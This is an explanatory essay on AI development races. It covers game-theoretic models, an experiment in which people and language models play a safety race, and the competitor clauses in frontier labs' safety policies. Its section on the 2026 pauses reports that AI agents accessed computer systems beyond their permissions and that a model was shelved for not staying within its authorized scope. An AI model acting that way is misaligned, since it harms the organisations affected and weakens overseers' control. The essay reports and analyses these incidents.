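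*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers countries that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In its model, the loss from catastrophe can exceed the gain from a safe victory. If a safe victory is worth 100 and a catastrophe −1,000, even a country certain to win the race would have an expected payoff of −65 from racing (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000). Self-interest may then favour a moratorium.

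The disagreement is mostly about whether one competitor's restraint reduces the danger. In the five-firm example it does, because each firm controls the safety of its own AI. Raising the shared loss from 100 to 1,000 cuts the equilibrium chance of disaster from 28.6 to 6.8 percent. But each firm's expected loss rises from 14.3 to 49, because the firms don't become careful enough to make up for the larger disaster.

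### Choices made only once

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that such a static race leaves out what firms can observe and how they might coordinate, which matter a lot when a firm can see its rival stop and respond by stopping too.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm can sometimes benefit by committing itself to slower, safer development, because its competitors slow down in response. In the two-firm example, if one firm commits to putting only 10 percent into speed, its rival's best response is to drop from 20 to about 15.5 percent. The chance of disaster falls from 20 to 13 percent, and the firm that made the commitment gets a payoff of 22 instead of 20. Its rival gets 38, so each firm would rather the other committed first. If the rival doesn't believe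 the promise and stays at 20 percent, the firm that keeps its promise gets only 13.

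## Experiments in which people and language models play an AI race

Formal models usually assume that every team works out its best choice. Real developers may instead copy whoever is doing well, or take chances because they have fallen behind. Computer scientists have built a model in which developers imitate successful competitors, and have since had people and language models play a similar race. People chose the unsafe option more than half the time, but their choices didn't follow the pattern the researchers had predicted. The language models played very differently from people and from one another.

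### How unsafe habits spread

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models 100 developers who race in pairs for a prize. An unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers compare their earnings from time to time and tend to copy whoever earns more.

Suppose *s* is 1.5 and two safe developers earn 50 each in a given time. Two unsafe developers finish their races sooner, so each averages 75 × (1 − *p*) in the same time. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and averages 150 × (1 − *p*), while the safe one gets almost nothing.

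Safe play is better for both developers if 50 is more than 75 × (1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent. But safe play spreads only if safe developers earn more than unsafe ones against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Against such a rival, safe developers average 25 and unsafe developers average 112.5 × (1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent.

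| Risk of a setback | Risk if *s* is 1.5 | Play that spreads | Play that earns developers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/*s* | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Between the two limits | 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 1 − 1/(3*s*) | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

At a risk of 60 percent, two safe developers get 50 each and two unsafe ones get 30 each. If only one is unsafe, it gets 60 and the safe one gets nothing, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67 percent it becomes an assurance game, but unsafe play still spreads until the risk reaches 78 percent, because a safe developer gets nothing when it meets an unsafe one.

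In many repeated games, players can protect cooperation by starting safe and then copying their rival's last move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, report that this doesn't help in a short race, because the unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and copying it afterwards doesn't win the lead back. Penalties can help, since safe play spreads throughout the middle region if safe developers can halt an unsafe rival, even by halting themselves.

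The upper limit of the middle region also rises with the number of competitors, reaching 94 percent with five developers, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins. However, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe play in simulations where a few developers had many rivals and most had few.

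Han and his co-authors advise against restraining developers when the risk is below the lower limit. But they count only the developers' own earnings, so the advice is sound only if outsiders bear little of the harm.

For long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, they even recommend encouraging risk. In their example without monitoring, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones until the risk of a setback reaches 50 percent. Yet developers who start safe and then copy their rival displace unsafe ones once that risk passes 25 percent. The thresholds differ because they assume, oddly, that a developer copying an unsafe rival's moves runs no risk of a setback. If the copier ran the same risk, both thresholds would be 50 percent.

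### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other person's company.

1. In every round, both players choose safe or unsafe at the same time. A safe choice moves a player 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps.
2. If both are safe, each earns 1 unit. If both are unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
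3. After the fifth round, and after every later one, the race ends with a probability of 20 percent. It lasts nine rounds on average.
4. The player with more steps wins 100 units, worth £2. Players who tie get 50 each.
5. The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance is the share of rounds in which that player was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Tied players face the same risk, but a loser faces none.

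Players saw each other's moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk after every round. The maximum was the only rule that differed between versions of the game. For players who make the same choice in every round, the average payoffs are:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
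| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, both players gain by being unsafe, so there is no dilemma. The other two versions look like assurance games, but a player can also switch between safe and unsafe moves during the race. One unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to beat a player who is always safe. When the maximum risk is 60 percent, that one move carries a risk of less than 7 percent and raises the player's average payoff from 59 to about 103.

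### Neither prediction held

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict unsafe play, and measured that attitude beforehand with a choice of gambles.

The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people chose unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent version and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent version. Their choice of gamble made no detectable difference to how often they chose unsafe.

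The two researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing that people weren't playing as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was more common in this version, at 64 percent, than in the other two, and the differences are statistically significant in direct comparisons (*p* = 0.027 and 0.016, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). But they ran the three versions on different dates, with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer significant.

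### Following the rival's last move

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. These exploratory findings are weaker evidence, because a search through many possible patterns will turn up some by chance. The table shows the results of their fullest regression and the type of regression they had registered in advance. A positive coefficient means more unsafe play.

| Predictor of an unsafe choice | Fullest regression | Registered type |
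|---|---|---|
| The rival was unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |
| The player was unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (*p* between 0.05 and 0.1) | Not included |

The link with the rival's last move is the strongest. A coefficient of 0.607 would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 65 percent. But the coefficient is less than half as large in the registered type of regression, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play. Part of the link may therefore come from some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, rather than from players responding to each other.

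The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies when both players were safe in the last round. If the player was unsafe and the rival safe, it becomes about +0.17, so being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play. In a simpler regression with one average effect of position, the coefficient is 0.065 and not significant.

First-round choices predict later ones more clearly when the regression leaves out the other moves and the players' positions (0.291, *p* below 0.05). People who start with an unsafe choice may prefer to play that way, so the link doesn't show that an early risk causes later ones. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these links as causal.

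### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested seven language models in the two-player game. Each model raced against copies of itself, and the team compared 60 records of its play with the 340 complete records from people.

Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give rates at each risk level over the whole race (the figures for people leave out the first round):

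| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

None of these players comes close to the evolutionary prediction for the experiment, which is 99 percent unsafe play at the lowest risk level, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit an evolutionary model to people's choices only by assuming a lot of random behaviour.

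Against a copy of itself, Claude Opus 5 played unsafely in almost every round when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high, which is close to the best play for the pair. Copies tend to make the same choice, which makes cooperation easier, so the result doesn't show what Claude would do against a different model that was trying to beat it.

Players who are unsafe equally often can also behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about as often as people did. But when Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. It accounted for 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, which played unsafe much less often than people did. The team also sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and found all eleven among people but only two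 in Claude Opus 5's races.

Small changes to the instructions could outweigh these differences. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious or fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company asked such a model for advice on a real race, the advice might therefore reflect little more than the attitude the company had written into the prompt.

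It's also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this understanding only in Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model that isn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent of those that required working out the current state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. The seven may have understood the game better, but we can't tell from their moves alone.

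### Three to five players

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither language model showed the steady decline in safety that the evolutionary model would suggest as groups grow. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed with the number of players, so these races can't isolate the effect of adding a rival.

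GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last if its instructions didn't describe the executive. When they described the executive as fond of risk, the rates were 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because unsafe moves are faster, so the players who take the most risks tend to end up in front. The same problem affects the data on people, and could hide a real tendency to take risks after falling behind.

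### From the game to AI companies

The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Showing this would require a comparison with people who develop the same technology alone or compete for a smaller prize. The stakes were also tiny. Someone may gamble with £2 for fun, while an executive responsible for billions could be more cautious or under much greater pressure to win.

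The risk was also private, and a player who lost the race did not face it. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival is always unsafe, a player who is also always unsafe gets 6.8 on average. A player who is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards stays half a step behind, never faces the setback and gets 16.6. Falling behind would not protect an AI company from a shared disaster in this way.

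People tend to match a rival's last move, which also fits many experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and this is the finding most likely to apply to real AI development. If AI executives behave similarly, one careless release could lead to others, and visible restraint could spread in the same way. But the players saw every unsafe choice as soon as the round ended, while AI companies see each other's launches and usually have to guess how much testing came before them.

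The players also had no way to make agreements. In the 60 percent version, a pair that stayed safe throughout would have earned 59 each, more than twice what two unsafe players could expect. A promise would not have removed the temptation to make one unsafe move and win, but the other player would have seen that move and could have responded unless the race ended in that round. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments test commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns.

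## Promises to pause and the pauses of 2026

Unlike the players in these races, AI companies can make promises to each other. In 2023 Anthropic publicly promised to pause whenever it could not handle the dangers of its next model. By February 2026 it had replaced that pledge with promises that depend on what its rivals do. But in the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else, after their AI agents accessed computer systems they were not supposed to.

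### How the pause pledge changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level. It promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build a model but could not yet take the precautions for that model's level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. During a pause, its partners would keep using models it had already tested.

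In 2023, Anthropic measured a model's danger by what the model added to tools people already had, such as search engines. A company using that measure could argue that its own dangerous model added nothing once a competitor had released a similar one. Anthropic ruled out this argument to avoid a race to the bottom. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments before loosening its rules.

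A footnote in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the total risk and press the American government to regulate.

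Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list alone. In an appendix it makes three promises about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
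| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it is safe | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has adopted a much better precaution, which Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's working test for a "highly capable" model is demanding. The model must be able to fit two years of AI progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year.

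None of the three promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries people most. The first lapses when Anthropic loses its lead, and the best model has recently kept its place for only about seven weeks. Under the second, Anthropic will be careful if the others are, as in an assurance game. But a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from this promise, and Anthropic itself judges the evidence. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the July version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

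OpenAI made a similar exception but attached more conditions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* later confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of the company's approach. Google DeepMind warned in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that it might follow its own protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. By mid-2025, all three companies had given themselves some room to relax their commitments if their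 rivals were careless.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

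In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons.

1. **Its tests were often inconclusive.** Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. That didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.
2. **Politics had changed.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had turned towards growth and competitiveness.
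3. **One company may be unable to take the strictest precautions.** Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the world's most capable state hackers was not yet possible, and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The weakest part of this case is that, as Anthropic itself wrote, the situation in which it paused and careless rivals pressed on "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also wrote that it had introduced its third level of safeguards alone at a reasonable cost. Its early restraint also seems to have spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, rivals copied the pledge before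 anyone had to give up a lead to keep it.

Critics also doubted that OpenAI's policy would restrain the company much. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and called its danger thresholds moderately worrying, especially for cyberattacks.

The argument that a second careless company adds little risk is much stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival already offers an unguarded model that can help a criminal with a weapon, Anthropic's safeguards would prevent few attacks, because the criminal would use the rival's model. The argument is weaker when the danger is that a company loses control of its own system. If each careless company independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, a second one raises the total chance from 10 to 19 percent, so it adds almost as much risk as the first. The incidents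 of 2026 were closer to this second kind of danger, which may be why the companies stopped without first asking what their rivals were doing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

| Company | What it stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | For two weeks, as announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
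| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations, and its riskier training environments | Disclosed on 31 August; the environments stayed paused for several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and much internal use of its most capable models | From about 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, reported shelved on 28 September |

During the first pause, OpenAI strengthened the security of its research systems and monitored its models more closely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the level it called "Critical" for cyberattacks. It held back the largest run while it tried smaller ones, and gave the restart date in *Path to Astra* (2026). In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because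 OpenAI had not yet moved them to safer systems. OpenAI acknowledged that the changes had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

Some of the paused work was meant to make AI safer. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to secure systems, so it evidently saw the delay to that research as a problem. A pause gives safety researchers more time only if they can keep working during it.

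Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They were narrower than OpenAI's, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after disclosing them.

OpenAI's second pause covered training, evaluation and any work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said it had repaired weaknesses in its research systems and improved its ability to monitor models and shut them down.

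OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that wanted to pause for exactly as long as OpenAI, and relied on its announcements, would have paused for three extra weeks. Outsiders also could not confirm that all the repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

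### What happened to the companies that paused

Rivals kept releasing models. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. During OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

OpenAI also lost its tie for first place on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. On 7 September, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each had 53 points, but by the end of the month Opus 5.5 led with 58. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, though, so it must have built the model before then. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably set OpenAI back more than the 11-day pause did, since it gave up a model it had planned to release within weeks.

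OpenAI's revenue showed no sign of damage. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that annual revenue was running at more than $40 billion, and by late September Axios's unnamed sources put the rate near $70 billion. The rise is suspiciously large for six weeks, and the two figures may not count the same things. Investors don't seem to have been deterred either. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September, compared with $852 billion in March, according to Reuters.

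These figures are weak evidence of how much a developer loses by pausing. Customers pay for models already on sale, and OpenAI kept selling those while it stopped training new ones. It also began releasing Astra on 3 September, between the two pauses, and sales of the new model could have hidden any loss. The loss from a pause in training would appear months later, when the next model was delayed. Even then, estimating it would require guessing when that model would otherwise have come out. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, its closest competitor, doesn't help much, because Anthropic had also paused some of its work.

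As a rough estimate, if the second pause delayed OpenAI's next leading model by 11 days and a lead lasts seven weeks, OpenAI would lose a little over a fifth of that model's time in the lead. The actual delay could be shorter, because engineers can do other useful work during a pause, or longer, if interrupted training has to restart.

The precautions that stay in place after a pause may take up more computing power than the pause itself. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored models. If the company had switched everything off for the 11 days, it would have lost about 3 percent of a year's computing power. A year of monitoring uses more than that if the monitored models account for more than 15 percent of OpenAI's computing.

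The pauses may not count as restraint, because a company in OpenAI's position may stop and repair its systems purely to protect its business. OpenAI was facing angry politicians and possible claims from organisations its agents had affected, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. The pauses show that companies will stop for a week or two without their rivals when their own systems have caused visible harm, but that is poor evidence of whether a company would stop for six months over a danger that has not yet appeared.

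A pause could also disrupt a company's plans to sell shares to the public. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer had told staff in August that a listing could come as early as 2027. OpenAI may therefore have changed its explanation for the timing more than the timing itself. Anthropic's narrower pause didn't prevent its record-breaking listing in November, but nobody can tell whether the pause affected the price.

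### A call to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which gathered 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and so improve faster than people could understand or control. They also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

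The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the arrangements before the government became involved. Such common knowledge could be enough to slow the companies if they are in an assurance game, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

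On 12 September, Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also worried by the July incident at OpenAI, and said that less serious ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He did not want a moratorium. As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* explains, he wanted capabilities to grow slowly enough for safety research and testing to keep up, and proposed three steps:

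1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices, with roughly the same access as the staff who assess risk.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the growth of capabilities.
3. Governments extend the coordination to other countries, including authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second may violate competition law because it requires rivals to agree on how fast to develop their products, so Amodei asked for waivers. He also accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries.

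*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three competing laboratories replied to Amodei's proposal within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details needed work. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, he linked the proposal to his company's own call for an industry standards body.

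Altman added the next day that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start giving the public confidence in their safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Each company can do that on its own, but Amodei's legal worry still applies to a joint limit on the speed of development.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. On 15 September he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had also just stopped work without an agreement, which gives his view some support. But delaying one faulty model does not limit how fast a company's models improve.

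In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin writes that the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Strictly, that describes an assurance game, in which the replies of 12 September could help to slow the race.

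### Whose interests would a slowdown serve?

Sceptics noticed that a slowdown would benefit some of the people calling for it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, had overtaken OpenAI, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. He does not think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to have the rules written in their favour.

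The timing supports the sceptics. When Berkowitz wrote, the midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The companies also promised very little. Altman and Amodei offered to admit evaluators, but neither named a rate at which his models would improve, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

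Other evidence fits the sceptical reading less well. Amodei and more than a thousand others had signed the July statement before the political alarm of September, and many of them worked for companies that were not in the lead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, complained that AI companies were putting competition ahead of safety, so at least some of the concern inside the companies was aimed at their own leaders. The calls may also have been expensive, since according to Martin, shares in AI companies fell after the essay, just as Anthropic was preparing its listing.

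Whether a slowdown would protect the leader depends on the rule. If every company has to take twice as long over each new model, a company that is two months ahead may end up four months ahead. If a rule limits only the most capable models, followers can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei's call to slow the frontier could therefore hurt Anthropic if it applied only to the leaders, which might partly explain why Musk, whose company was behind, liked it. (Musk also rents data centres to Anthropic, so his interests are hard to untangle.)

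An executive can be sincerely worried and still prefer rules that suit his company, so Sacks's challenge is a better test than guessing at motives. The results so far are mixed. OpenAI began its second pause eight days after Altman endorsed pacing, and then gave up a model it had planned to sell. But it paused because its agents had again gone outside their permitted bounds, and it restarted as soon as it had made repairs. Neither company has yet slowed down when nothing had gone wrong.

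## When two rival firms would slow down without a rule

Two competitors can both hold back without a law or a contract if each expects that speeding up would make the other speed up too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*. Five weeks after that paper, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they asked whether firms that care only about profit need an enforceable agreement to slow down. The answer depends mainly on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research.

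### Capability, safety and a shared danger

Their model has two firms and works as follows.

1. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm can change its speed at any moment.
2. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. It marks how capable the best system can be without being dangerous.
3. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard of disaster. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
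4. A firm's profit is exp(*α* × its own capability − *β* × its rival's capability), where exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*, and *α* is larger than *β*.
5. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

In one of their examples, Fudenberg and Koh set *α* to 2, *β* to 1, *r* to 3 and *g* to 0.5. With these values, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by 7.4 and cuts its rival's by 63 percent. If both firms gain a unit, each earns 2.7 times as much.

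The danger depends on how far the best system is above the threshold, not on how fast it is improving. Two firms that pause above the threshold therefore stay in danger until safety research catches up.

### Racing, pacing and the two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing plan, in which a firm always goes at full speed, with a pacing plan. Under the pacing plan, two firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed *g*, so they are never in danger. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, and the firm in front decides whether and when to wait for it.

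In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*) = 0.5, and each firm's expected discounted profit is 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 times its current rate of profit. If both race, their profits grow at rate 1, but the hazard acts as extra discounting, so the multiple is 1/(3 − 1 + hazard).

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | One races, the other always paces | Plans that are equilibria |
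|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 and 0.303 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 and 0.256 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 and 0.238 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 0.5 here. This is how much faster each firm's profit grows when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below 0.5, each firm gains more from the extra growth than it loses from the hazard.

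The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*, or 1 here. This is the growth a leader gives up by slowing to speed *g* while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above 1, the leader would rather slow down and keep both firms safe for as long as its lead lasts.

The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*β*, so firms can get stuck over a wider range of hazards when each firm's progress reduces its rival's profits more. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

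At a hazard of 0.3, each firm gets more from racing than from pacing, and a rule that slowed both would cost them money. About nine-tenths of the value of racing comes in the first unit of time, when the chance of disaster is 26 percent. Disaster is eventually certain if the firms never stop, but they discount the future so heavily that this hardly matters to them. It would matter to everyone else, whose losses the model leaves out. Talks between the firms wouldn't help, because the case for slowing down rests on harm to outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they took some of that harm into account.

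At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would rather pace than race, but they may still race because each expects the other to. If they had to choose a speed once and for all, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would do better by racing whether the other paced (0.417 versus 0.400) or raced (0.345 versus 0.256). They can escape the dilemma because each can see the other speed up and respond. This makes their choice more like an assurance game, in which each prefers to pace if the other does.

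### Why pausing alone can fail

Suppose the hazard is 0.9, the firms are level at the threshold, and one slows to speed *g* while its rival races forever. The slower firm gets 0.256 instead of 0.345. Its slowing doesn't reduce the danger, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm.

A firm with a lead can delay the danger by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader at the threshold whose rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader paces and the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, and neither firm is in danger until then. If the rival then starts pacing too, the leader's payoff is 0.370. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to race too, the leader's payoff is 0.340. Racing from the start would have given the leader 0.345, so whether pacing first is worthwhile depends on what the rival does after catching up.

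At a hazard of 1.2, the same leader gets 0.322 by waiting, even if the rival races on afterwards, and 0.313 by racing immediately. A firm in the lead would therefore abandon the racing plan. That plan is no longer an equilibrium, because Fudenberg and Koh require a plan to be each firm's best choice in every position. But two firms that are exactly level, each certain that the other will race, still have no reason to slow down, even when the danger is great.

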